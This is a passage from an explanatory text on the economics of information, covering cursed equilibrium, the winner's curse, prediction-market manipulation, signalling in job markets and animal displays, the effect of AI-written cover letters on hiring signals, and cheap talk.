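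Because prices move like this, markets can avoid the information cascades of the previous section. On the riverside street, Carol bought insurance regardless of her own signal, because two neighbours had bought it and the price had not changed. Suppose instead that the insurer responds to those purchases by charging a premium that would be fair if there were a 75 percent chance that the street is flood-prone. If Carol's signal points to safety, she puts the chance at 57 percent and finds the policy too expensive. If it points to floods, she puts the chance at 88 percent and buys, so her choice again reveals her signal.

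### What people bid

Samuelson and Bazerman gave the takeover problem to 123 unpaid people and to 66 who could earn money. Thaler reports that more than 90 percent of each group bid above zero, and most bids were between 50 and 75. In a later experiment, 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw the company's true value and their own profit or loss after each one. Five learned to bid 1 or less, and the others showed no sign of learning.

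People make a related mistake in auctions for something worth the same to every bidder. The highest bid tends to come from whoever has overestimated the value most, so winning is evidence that the item is worth less than the winner estimated. Bidders who don't allow for this pay too much, which is known as the winner's curse. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students in 48 auctions. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

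Winning an auction against more rivals is worse news about the object's value, because more people thought it was worth less. Bidders should therefore bid more cautiously as the group grows, but in experiments by Kagel and Levin they bid more aggressively. Groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $4.68.

In the laboratory, managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts in their work, did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but didn't carry over there.

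Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret. One analysis of 1,223 oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, while another, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the companies made money. Even in the second analysis, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids.

### Cursed equilibrium

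*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) proposes that people correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the size of this error. Each player believes that the others follow their average pattern of behavior with probability χ, whatever they know, and otherwise respond to their information as they actually do. In a cursed equilibrium, everyone does what is best given this mistaken belief.

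The effect on an observer who sees an action is simple:

cursed posterior = (1 − χ) × correct posterior + χ × prior

At χ = 0 this is Bayes' rule. At χ = 1 the player is fully cursed and learns nothing about the others' information from what they do.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a car priced at $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Only the owner of a lemon would sell at that price. But the buyer thinks the car is good with probability χ/2, so she values it at $1,500 × χ and buys if χ is more than 2/3. By a similar calculation, Ruth accepts the losing bet in the card game if χ is more than 3/4.

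In the takeover problem, a fully cursed buyer knows that a bid of 40 succeeds 40 percent of the time, but thinks the companies she gets this way are worth 75 to her on average, the same as the average for all companies. She expects a bid of b to earn her (b/100) × (75 − b), which is highest at b = 37.5. A buyer with χ = 0.5 bids 30.

The theory therefore explains why people bid at all, but even its most extreme version predicts lower bids than the 50 to 75 that Samuelson and Bazerman observed. It also implies, oddly, as Eyster and Rabin acknowledge, that a fully cursed buyer would bid for a company that everybody knows is worth less to her than to its owners.

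Eyster and Rabin compared cursed equilibrium with standard equilibrium, in which χ = 0, on data from experiments on trade, auctions, voting and the disclosure of information. With one exception, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than χ = 0.

### Inference from an acceptance that has not happened

If the trouble comes from how people think about other people, it should disappear when no one else is involved. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) replaced the owners with 100 cards, numbered from 0 to 99 and shown face down on a computer screen. A participant made a bid and picked a card. If her bid was at least as high as the card's number, she paid the bid and received one and a half times the number. Otherwise nothing happened. The arithmetic is the same as in the takeover problem, but there is no seller who knows or decides anything.

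People still bid too much. In another version, the numbers ranged from 20 to 119, so the best bid was 40 and careful bidders could expect a profit. More than 80 percent of bids were too high. Charness and Levin then simplified the task by making half the cards worth 0 and half worth 99. Bidding 50 makes no sense in this version because it wins only the worthless cards that a bid of 0 would win. The only real alternative to 0 is 99, which earns 49.5 half the time and loses 99 the other half.

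| Task | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company worth 0 to 100, with a seller | 0 | 37.5 | Most bid 50 to 75 |
| Cards worth 0 to 99 | 0 | 37.5 | Average bids of 29 to 39 |
| Cards worth 20 to 119 | 40 | 62.5 | Average bids of 63 and 68 |
| Cards worth 0 or 99 | 0 | 0 | 30 to 59 percent of bids were 0 |

Strictly, cursed equilibrium predicts no mistakes with the cards, because there is no other player whose information a participant could neglect. Charness and Levin allow that a looser version might apply, in which people know how often a bid succeeds but don't think about which cards it wins. The average bids for cards worth 0 to 99 and for cards worth 20 to 119 seem to support this, but averages can mislead. In one group that bid on cards worth 0 to 99, 40 percent of bids were 0 and the average was 29, so the other bids averaged nearly 50.

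The results with the two-value cards count against even the looser version. Many participants bid 99, which a fully cursed bidder would never do, because she thinks that a bid of 0 has an even chance of winning a card worth 74.25 to her.

When Charness and Levin described the possible bids to 46 other people as plain lotteries, with the chances and amounts worked out, 39 chose well, taking the lottery that corresponded to bidding 0. So the earlier bidders went wrong because they had trouble working out what would follow from each bid, not just because they were fond of risk.

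Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, used a voting game that needs almost no arithmetic to look for the source of this trouble. A computer draws a ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The participant doesn't see it, but two computerised voters do. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a known probability and otherwise votes red. The participant casts the third vote and earns $2 if the majority vote matches the ball's colour.

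Suppose nine of the ten balls are red. The participant should still vote blue, even though the ball is probably red. If it is red, the other two votes have already decided the outcome, so her vote can matter only if the ball is blue. This is true however many of the balls are red. Even after many rounds, 79 percent of participants failed to vote this way without feedback, and 50 percent failed with it.

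Other participants saw the two computerised votes before casting their own. If the votes differed, the ball had to be blue, and only 22 percent failed to use this. Esponda and Vespa then had those who succeeded play the original game, where they voted without seeing the other votes. Seventy-nine percent of them failed to make the same inference when they had to imagine the votes.

*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) builds this difference into a theory. Its players infer correctly from events they observe but neglect the information in events that are only hypothetical. The theory fits the voting game better than the original does, but people do not always infer correctly from what they observe. In the urn experiments of the previous section, people saw every earlier guess and still misjudged how much to learn from it.

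In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) gave 1,164 people five classic decision problems, including an auction and an election, in which the choice matters only in some circumstances. When they asked people to assume those circumstances held, the usual mistakes fell by about half in four of the problems. In two of the problems, they also tried just telling people when their choice would matter, which made no significant difference. A bidder for the oil company would probably do better to imagine that the owners have already said yes, and then ask what the company is worth.

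### Traders who want to move the price

People who never trade can also learn from prices. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30 percent. But a candidate's supporters might bet on a win to make their candidate look stronger.

The dealer's calculation shows when such manipulation would work. Suppose that 20 percent of traders are informed, 60 percent trade at random, and 20 percent always buy because they want a high price. A dealer who knows this treats a purchase as slightly weaker evidence than before and a sale as stronger. He asks 158 and bids 137.5, and his prices are still right on average. A dealer who doesn't know about the manipulators misreads the trades. If the asset is worth 100, half of all trades are purchases, so his price doesn't tend to fall towards 100.

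In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested whether manipulation makes prices less accurate. They ran laboratory markets in which some traders were paid more if the price ended up high. Those traders did offer higher prices, but the others allowed for it, and prices stayed as accurate as before. In a 2009 model, Hanson and Oprea showed that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. Someone who trades to move the price loses money on average to better-informed traders, which gives others a reason to become better informed.

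That argument holds only if informed traders have enough money to oppose the manipulator. In a 2013 laboratory experiment, Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and David Porter gave manipulators ample funds and strong incentives, and the manipulators ruined the market's forecasts and misled people who relied on them. In a field experiment reported in 2025, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random bets in 817 real prediction markets. The effects on prices faded but were still visible 60 days later, and markets with more traders were harder to move. So manipulation tends to fail in busy markets whose traders expect it, but its effects can last in quiet ones.

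### Informed betting on Polymarket

Polymarket, a large prediction market, records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can study them, though the accounts don't carry names. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) collects 1.2 billion trades made between November 2022 and April 2026. Forecasts were more accurate in markets with a wider gap between buying and selling prices. This may be because those markets had a larger share of informed traders, which widens the gap in the dealer's table. The paper likewise suggests that obscure markets attract specialists rather than casual gamblers. However, forecasts were less accurate in markets that scored higher on a standard measure of informed trading, so such measures should be interpreted with care.

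In the dealer's market, informed traders' profits come from uninformed traders' losses. *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* (CBS News) describes an analysis in which more than half of accounts lost money on the 2026 elections. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because most people who bet on unlikely outcomes lose even when the price is fair.

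Some bets have looked much better informed. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that in the hours before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024, six new accounts bought contracts on the strike for as little as ten cents each. They made about $1.2 million. In April 2026, American prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 from 13 trades. It was the first federal indictment for insider trading in a prediction market.

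Insiders' bets can reveal secrets to anyone watching. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) points out that if speculators can spot these bets as they happen, so can armies and intelligence agencies. It examined 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes and identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military events.

A suspicious account may not belong to an insider. If one in a hundred people who buy at ten cents has inside information and always wins, while the others win one time in ten, then an insider is ten times as likely to win as anyone else. Even so, a win raises the probability that the buyer is an insider from 1 percent to only about 9 percent. A new account and a large bet placed hours before the event are further evidence, but anyone who searches tens of thousands of bets for such patterns will find some that arose by chance.

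An account's other bets can help explain a suspicious win. The *New York Times* raised questions about a trader who had won bets on the 2026 Senate elections. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting story* (Abrams, 2026) then looked at the trader's other bets and found a broader record that suggested other explanations.

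## Signals that cost more to fake

The owner of a good used car wants buyers to know that it is good, but they have little reason to take his word for it, since the owner of a bad car would say the same. A guarantee can be more convincing. Suppose a buyer will pay $1,000 more for a car that comes with a year of free repairs, because she takes the offer as a sign that the car is good. The owner of a good car expects those repairs to cost him $200, and the owner of a bad car expects them to cost $1,500. Only the owner of the good car gains by making the offer, so the buyer is right to believe it. If the repairs on a bad car cost only $600, both owners would make the offer, and the buyer could not use it to tell the cars apart.

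Economists call such an action a signal. (In the cascade models, the same word meant a private piece of evidence.)

### Schooling that teaches nothing

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) applied this reasoning to job applicants, whose productivity employers can't see when hiring. He took the words "signal" and "index" from Jervis, but used "signal" for anything applicants can change about themselves, such as their education, and "index" for what they can't change, such as their age. Applicants needn't think of themselves as signalling, since they may stay in school just because employers pay educated people more.

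In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2. Schooling of length y costs a less able worker y and a more able worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. It doesn't change what either produces. Employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce, and they believe that anyone with at least y* of schooling produces 2 and anyone with less produces 1. The only sensible choices are therefore no schooling and exactly y*, since any other amount adds costs without raising pay.

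A less able worker earns 1 without schooling and is left with 2 − y* if he gets it, so he stays out of school if y* is more than 1. A more able worker is left with 2 − y*/2, so she goes to school if y* is less than 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, the types separate, meaning they act differently and the action reveals the type. The table shows the outcomes at three values of y*.

| Schooling that employers ask for (y*) | Less able worker's pay minus cost, with schooling | More able worker's pay minus cost, with schooling | Either worker's pay, without schooling | Who goes to school |
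|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | Only the more able |
| 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | Nobody |

Employers see how much their workers produce and adjust their beliefs. If y* is 0.8, they pay everyone 2 and discover that some workers produce only 1. If it is 2.2, they pay everyone 1 and discover that some produce 2. Their beliefs match what they see only when y* is between 1 and 2, and Spence calls that match an equilibrium.

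The types separate because schooling costs them different amounts. If it cost everyone y, a less able worker would gain as much from it as a more able one, so both would go to school or neither would. The smaller the difference in cost, the narrower the range of y* that separates them. If schooling cost the more able 0.9y instead of y/2, y* would have to lie between 1 and 1.11. The cost must also depend on the ability the employer cares about, so a degree can be good evidence for one job and useless for another.

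Since schooling doesn't change what anyone produces, the economy gets nothing for its cost. Suppose half of all workers are more able. If nobody could get schooling, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With y* at 1.5, the less able get 1 and the more able have 1.25 left after paying for schooling, so everybody is worse off. The more able still go to school because employers would otherwise take them for less able workers and pay them 1. They gain from the system only if they are scarce enough. If 80 percent of workers are less able, the average wage without schooling is 1.2, while with schooling and y* at 1.2, the more able have 1.4 left.

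### Equilibria in which schooling reveals less

The same workers and employers can also settle on an outcome in which schooling reveals nothing about ability. Suppose half of all workers are more able, and employers think schooling has nothing to do with ability. They pay everyone 1.5, so nobody goes to school. The two types of worker pool, meaning they act alike. The employers' belief is false to the extent that schooling is easier for the more able, but they never meet an educated applicant who might change their minds.

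More and less able workers can also pool by getting the same amount of schooling. If employers pay 1.5 to anyone with schooling of at least 0.4, and 1 to anyone with less, a less able worker who gets 0.4 keeps 1.1 after the cost of schooling and a more able one keeps 1.3. Both amounts are more than 1, so everyone gets the schooling to avoid being taken for less able, and employers can't use it to tell the two types apart.

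There are also equilibria in between. Suppose a quarter of the less able get schooling of 0.8, along with all of the more able. The likelihood ratio is 4, so an educated applicant is more able with probability 0.8, and employers pay 1.8. The less able who go to school are left with 1, the same as those who don't, so neither group wants to change. *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) calls this a semi-separating equilibrium.

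As with Ann and Ben's umbrella, the observer also needs to know which equilibrium people are in.

### Actions that nobody expects

Many of these equilibria depend on what observers would believe if they saw an action that no type takes, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine those beliefs. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, try to eliminate the unreasonable equilibria by restricting these beliefs.

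In their best-known example, an actor is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp with probability 0.1, and orders either beer or quiche for breakfast. Surly actors prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche. An observer sees the order and decides whether to challenge the actor to a duel. He wants to duel only if the actor is more likely than not to be a wimp. The actor gets 1 for having the breakfast he prefers and 2 for avoiding a duel.

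| Actor | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wimp | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Surly | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The types can't fully separate in equilibrium. If only wimps ate quiche, the observer would challenge everyone who ate it, and a wimp would do better to drink beer (a payoff of 2 instead of 1) because he minds beer less than being challenged.

In one equilibrium, surly and wimpy actors both drink beer. The observer learns nothing from the choice, still thinks the actor is 90 percent likely to be surly, and leaves him alone. Wimps choose beer because the observer would challenge anyone who ordered quiche.

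In another equilibrium, both types eat quiche. The observer again leaves the actor alone, but would challenge anyone who ordered beer. A surly actor gets 2 from quiche and would get only 1 from beer and a duel. This works only if the observer would think a beer drinker is probably a wimp, even though surly actors are the ones who prefer beer. Because he initially thinks a surly actor is nine times as likely as a wimp, he would have to believe that wimps are more than nine times as likely as surly actors to order beer.

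The intuitive criterion of Cho and Kreps rules out such beliefs. If some types could do better with the unexpected action than they do in equilibrium, and others could only do worse, the observer should assume that the actor is one of those who could gain. A wimp in the quiche equilibrium already gets 3 and could get at most 2 by ordering beer, while a surly actor gets 2 and could get 3. The observer should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is surly and leave him alone. But then surly actors will order beer, so the quiche equilibrium fails.

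The beer equilibrium passes the same test. A surly actor who drinks beer already gets 3, so only a wimp could gain by ordering quiche, and the observer is justified in challenging anyone who does.

In the schooling model with two types, the criterion leaves only the separating equilibrium with the least schooling, where y* is 1. If everyone goes without schooling and earns 1.5, a less able worker who got schooling of 0.6 would be left with at most 1.4, so he could only lose. A more able worker could be left with 1.7. Employers should therefore pay 2 to anyone with schooling of 0.6, and pooling breaks down.

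This can leave everyone worse off. If only 10 percent of workers are less able, pooling without schooling pays everyone 1.9. The criterion rules this out and selects an equilibrium in which the more able are left with 1.5 and the less able get 1.

With three or more types of worker, the criterion excludes less. Suppose a third type produces 3. Employers can rule out a less able worker as the one who got some unexpected amount of schooling only if it wouldn't be worthwhile for him even at a wage of 3. But a worker who produces 2 can't count on a wage of 3 for that much schooling, so she may not find it worthwhile. Wolitzky describes a stricter rule, due to Banks and Sobel, that excludes a type whenever some other type would gain from the action under a wider range of responses. That rule again leaves only the separating equilibrium with the least schooling, however many types there are.

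### What the intuitive criterion assumes

Cho and Kreps defended their criterion by imagining a speech. A surly actor who orders beer might tell the observer, "You should believe that I'm surly, because a wimp would have no reason to order this." The argument works only if the actor chose the beer deliberately, expecting the observer to reason this way. A beer the waiter brought by mistake is no evidence that the actor is surly. The actor must also be sure of what he would have got by doing what everyone expected.

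That last assumption is questionable. Once surly actors start ordering beer, only wimps are left eating quiche, so the observer will challenge anyone who eats it. A wimp can no longer count on the 3 points that were supposed to keep him from ordering beer. A related objection, known as the Stiglitz critique, is that if actors can make such speeches, the speeches and what observers infer from them should be part of the game.

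The criterion is also hard for real people to apply. Many participants in the voting experiments failed to learn from votes they had to imagine, and here the actor must imagine what an observer would infer from an order that nobody places.

Wolitzky describes other approaches that avoid the imaginary speech. One assumes that people have tried every action while learning to play, so observers have some experience of all of them. In another, proposed by Denti in 2021, the observer must make an effort to find out what the actor ordered. He won't make that effort to detect an order that nobody places, so he can't credibly threaten to challenge beer drinkers, and surly actors always drink beer. If looking takes too much effort, he doesn't look at all, and wimps eat quiche without being challenged, even though their breakfast would identify them if he looked. As looking becomes easier, more wimps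 switch to beer, until almost all of them drink it.

### Peacocks and sparrows

Biologists face a similar puzzle, because a peahen would like to mate with a healthy male, but every male would gain by seeming healthy. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a believable sign of health because it makes survival harder. He later argued that every reliable signal must be a handicap to whoever sends it, which became known as the handicap principle.

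Many biologists rejected Zahavi's idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of it. Males in the model differ in quality and choose how much to display, and any increase in display harms a low-quality male's survival more than a high-quality male's. In equilibrium, better males display more and females correctly infer their quality. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) point out that the model is nearly identical to earlier work on job markets by Spence and others, and argue that the model doesn't support Zahavi's claim.

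Their objection already applies to the schooling model. Less able workers stay out of school because of its cost, so they never bear that cost. More able workers do bear a cost, but it does nothing to keep the signal honest. If schooling cost them nothing and still cost the less able y, any y* above 1 would separate the two types, and nobody would bear any cost.

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) makes the same point with a toy model. An animal can signal any level of quality up to its own at no cost, but signalling a higher level kills it. Every animal then signals its true quality, at no cost. Signals can also be almost free under less drastic conditions, as long as the cost rises steeply once an animal exaggerates.

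Lachmann and colleagues contrast the peacock with the male sparrow, whose black bib shows how well he fights. A large bib takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. The bib is a reliable signal because a rival can test it by starting a fight. A peahen can't test a male's genes before mating, since they show only later in her offspring, so she has to rely on a signal that is costly to produce. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that animals will use low-cost signals when their interests coincide or the receiver can check the claim, and costly ones otherwise.

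Penalties imposed by others have a drawback, which is that honest animals suffer when someone misreads them. If sparrows often misjudged each other's bibs, even honest birds would get into fights. Natural selection should therefore favour signals that are easy to read. On the other hand, such penalties may last longer than production costs. A peacock's descendants may evolve a cheaper way to grow the same tail, whereas a sparrow can't reduce the punishment that other sparrows inflict. Lachmann and colleagues think that punishing liars could also help to keep human language honest, although words cost almost nothing to say. (The next section covers messages that are free even when false.)

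A signal can be reliable even when it costs every type the same, if some types benefit more from the response. Suppose that begging costs any chick 2, and that a meal is worth 3 to a hungry chick and 1 to a well-fed one. Only the hungry chick gains by begging, so parents can infer that a chick that begs is hungry. In general, a signal's reliability depends on how much each type gains from the observer's response, minus what the action costs that type.

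Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove a general version of this result. Whether an animal signals honestly depends on how its payoff would change if it signalled a little more or a little less. Adding the same amount to its payoff for every signal it could send doesn't change which signal is best. An honest signal can therefore have any cost, even a negative one, which means the signal would benefit the animal even if nobody responded to it. According to Penn and Számadó, signals were costly in Grafen's model because he also assumed that the worst males' signals had no cost.

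The toy model alone refutes the claim that honest signals must be costly. It doesn't show how common cost-free ones are, and Lachmann and colleagues accept that some costs can't take the required form. A predator that hears a chick begging, for example, is equally dangerous whether or not the chick is hungry. Measuring the costs of honest animals' signals can't answer the question either, because the relevant cost is the one a cheat would incur. A researcher would have to see what happens to animals with exaggerated signals, for instance by enlarging some sparrows' bibs.

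Signals may also be partly honest, as when a quarter of the less able workers went to school. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in a game that allowed both partly honest signalling and fully honest, costly signalling. Partly honest signalling was far more likely to evolve.

### Do employers pay for the signal?

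Schools teach skills, so the higher pay of educated people isn't in itself evidence of signalling. A diploma offers a cleaner test because the paper itself can't make anyone more productive. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared Americans who had barely passed the exams required for a diploma with others who had barely failed. The two groups had almost the same skills, but those who passed were more likely to get the diploma. If employers treated it as strong evidence of ability, those who passed should have earned noticeably more, but the study found little sign that they did.

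This evidence is only about the certificate, since both groups had completed the schooling behind it. Employers may also have learned enough from interviews and references that the diploma added little.

*Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2022) estimates the value of schooling as a signal, using reforms in Norway that made pupils stay in school longer. An employer who knows about the reform knows that the extra schooling was compulsory, so it isn't evidence of ability and should raise pay only if it made the pupils more productive. An employer who doesn't know about the reform will also pay for the ability that the extra schooling seems to show. The difference between the two effects on pay is the value of the signal.

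"Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments" estimates that a year of schooling in Norway raised a worker's pay by 7.9 percent, with 70 percent of that increase due to higher productivity and 30 percent, or about 2.4 percent of pay, due to signalling. The split depends on the assumption that employers knew about the school reforms in central municipalities but not elsewhere. If that assumption is right, schooling in Norway both raises productivity and acts as a signal, and Spence's example covers only the signalling, which is the smaller effect.

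### When cover letters became cheap

A tailored job application can work as a signal in the same way, because the applicant has to read the advertisement and think about it. Language models can now do that work in seconds. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies how this affected Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. It analyses 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site introduced its own tool for writing applications in April 2023.

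Each application consists of a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they fitted the job. Text that a worker had pasted from another application earned no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. Employers couldn't see this time, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

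| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's tool) |
| Price cut that improved the chance of being hired as much as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Scores when the same worker spent longer | Higher | Higher without the site's tool, lower with it |
| Change in the chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating, per point of score | +1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

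Before ChatGPT, workers who put more effort into their proposals tailored them better and were more likely to do the job well if hired, so employers had good reason to pay for a high tailoring score. After ChatGPT, the score no longer predicted good work, though effort still did.

The proposals' scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer use them to tell who had made an effort, so they gave the scores less weight, though they didn't ignore them completely.

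The loss of the signal may not explain every change in the comparison. The average number of applications per job also more than doubled, for example, and AI may have changed which jobs people posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore fitted a signalling model to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

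More able workers lost out partly because they tended to charge more. Without the proposals, employers relied more on price, and workers' country, reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Average pay fell by 5 percent. Employers as a group were no worse off, since lower prices made up for the weaker workers they hired.

These figures come from a simulated market where the signal is worthless, but in the real market it kept some value. They also depend on estimates of ability, which Galdin and Silbert inferred from workers' bids and effort rather than from a test. The observed fall in what employers would pay for a high score is firmer evidence than the simulated change in who gets hired.

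A tool can help each person who uses it while making the signal less useful to everyone. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to the same site's tool made workers' letters better tailored and employers more likely to contact them. The letters of weaker writers improved most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but that these applicants didn't get more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

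Cheaper writing doesn't have to destroy a signal. The economist Bo Cowgill, in the interview *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that AI can blur the differences between applicants or sharpen them, depending on the conditions. Spence's numbers show how both could happen. Suppose a tool cuts the cost of a letter of quality y to y/10 for less able workers and y/20 for more able ones. The types can still separate, but employers now have to ask for a quality between 10 and 20 instead of between 1 and 2. If no letter can be better than 5, even the best one costs a less able worker only 0.5, which is less than the 1 he gains by passing for more able, and the signal fails. But if the tool helps only people who understand the job, it widens the difference in cost and makes separation easier. (The later section on how measuring behaviour changes it considers what happens when observers don't know who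 is better at gaming a measure.)

Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could use tests that AI can't game, or hire more people for short trials. A trial lets the employer see the work itself, but the employer will sometimes pay for bad work.

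## Messages, silence and selected facts

The owner of a good used car can't convince a buyer just by saying it is good, since the owner of a bad one would say the same. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, commits the speaker to nothing and can't be checked. Speaking is still an action, though, so a listener can ask how probable the message is in each possible state of the world. The same question applies when someone stays silent or chooses which facts to mention.

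A message that takes no money or effort to send can be informative only if what the speaker wants the listener to do depends on the facts. Someone selling a car doesn't meet this condition, because he wants the highest price he can get whatever the car is like.

### When both sides want the same thing

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in his 1969 book *Convention*. Suppose a forager on a ridge can see whether the north wood or the south wood is rich in mushrooms. Her partner below can't see this, and they will share whatever he picks. She can wave a red scarf or a blue one.

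If she waves a red scarf for north and a blue one for south, and he follows this code, he always goes to the rich wood. The opposite code works just as well. Red means north only because of how the two of them use it, so a stranger who didn't know their code would learn nothing about the woods from seeing the red scarf.

In other equilibria, the scarf is useless. She might wave red whatever she sees, while he ignores the scarf and always goes north. Neither can do better by changing alone, because he wouldn't respond to a new colour and red gives him no information.

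Their common interest makes a perfect code possible with three woods and three scarves, but they can still get stuck with one that works only partly. Suppose she waves red or blue when north is rich, and green when either south or west is. On green he tosses a coin between south and west, so overall he finds the rich wood two times in three. She can't fix this alone, because he goes north on both red and blue.

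### A speaker who wants slightly more

Speakers and listeners often have interests that only partly align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a message can convey in such cases when sending it has no direct effect on either side's payoff.

Suppose a department needs between 0 and 1 million for next year, with all amounts equally likely. The department head knows the amount, x, but the finance director doesn't. The director wants to grant x, while the head wants x + b, where b is 0.05 million, or 50,000. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount they want.

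She can't convey the exact amount. If the director believed whatever figure she named, she would add 50,000 to it. If he subtracted 50,000 to allow for this, she would add 100,000.

A vaguer message can be believable, because a speaker who claims to need "a lot" instead of "a moderate amount" might get far more than she wants. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium the speaker always divides the range of possible states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the state is in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but gave a correct proof.

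To find the intervals, take two neighbouring ones, the first running from s to t and the second from t to u. The director grants the midpoint of whichever interval he hears, since that is the average need within it. The two grants are therefore (s + t)/2 and (t + u)/2. A head who needs exactly t must be indifferent between them, because otherwise heads just above or below t would switch messages. Her ideal grant, t + b, must then be halfway between the two:

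t + b = (s + 2t + u)/4, so u − t = (t − s) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b (0.2 in this example) longer than the one below it. If there are three intervals and the lowest has length L, then L + (L + 0.2) + (L + 0.4) = 1, so L is 0.133. The intervals run from 0 to 0.133, from 0.133 to 0.467 and from 0.467 to 1. Four intervals won't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

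| Number of intervals | Cut points | Grants | Director's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.5 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733 | 0.126 |

The typical error is again the square root of the average loss. All three rows are equilibria. In the first, which theorists call babbling, the director ignores everything the head says, so the head has no reason to say anything informative.

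Both prefer the equilibrium with three intervals. The head's average loss is always the director's plus b², so his errors hurt her as much as they hurt him. If she could commit to telling the exact truth, her average loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025. But once she knew the amount, she would want to exaggerate, and the director knows this.

The lowest interval is a quarter as long as the highest. The director gets a fairly precise idea of a head's needs when the head admits to needing little, because people who want larger grants have no reason to say this. A claim to need a lot is less precise, because it covers more than half of the range.

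In general, N intervals fit only if 2b × N × (N − 1) is less than 1. With b at 0.01, up to seven do. With b at 0.25 or more, the director can't learn anything from the head, even though both would grant more to a department that needed more. (The next section covers messages from an outright enemy.)

### Silence about facts that can be checked

Listeners can learn more if speakers are unable to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that most theoretical studies of direct communication either treat messages as cheap talk or assume that listeners can verify what they are told, which lets speakers withhold information but not misstate it.

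When people can only disclose a fact or withhold it, their silence can fully reveal it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates this with students who may show their grade averages or keep them private. The averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and observers judge each silent student by the average grade of all the silent students.

Suppose only students with grades of at least 3.8 disclose them. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone with a grade between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to disclose. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 disclose too. This continues until silence suggests a grade of 2.0 and nobody gains by staying silent.

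Economists call this process unravelling. It resembles the collapse of Akerlof's used-car market, except that the best remaining students leave the silent group by proving their quality, so observers end up knowing every grade.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a general version for a salesman who earns more commission when the buyer buys more. The salesman can report his data precisely, vaguely or not at all, but can't report anything false. Milgrom considers only equilibria in which the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, which rules out a buyer who ignores even precise, checkable facts.

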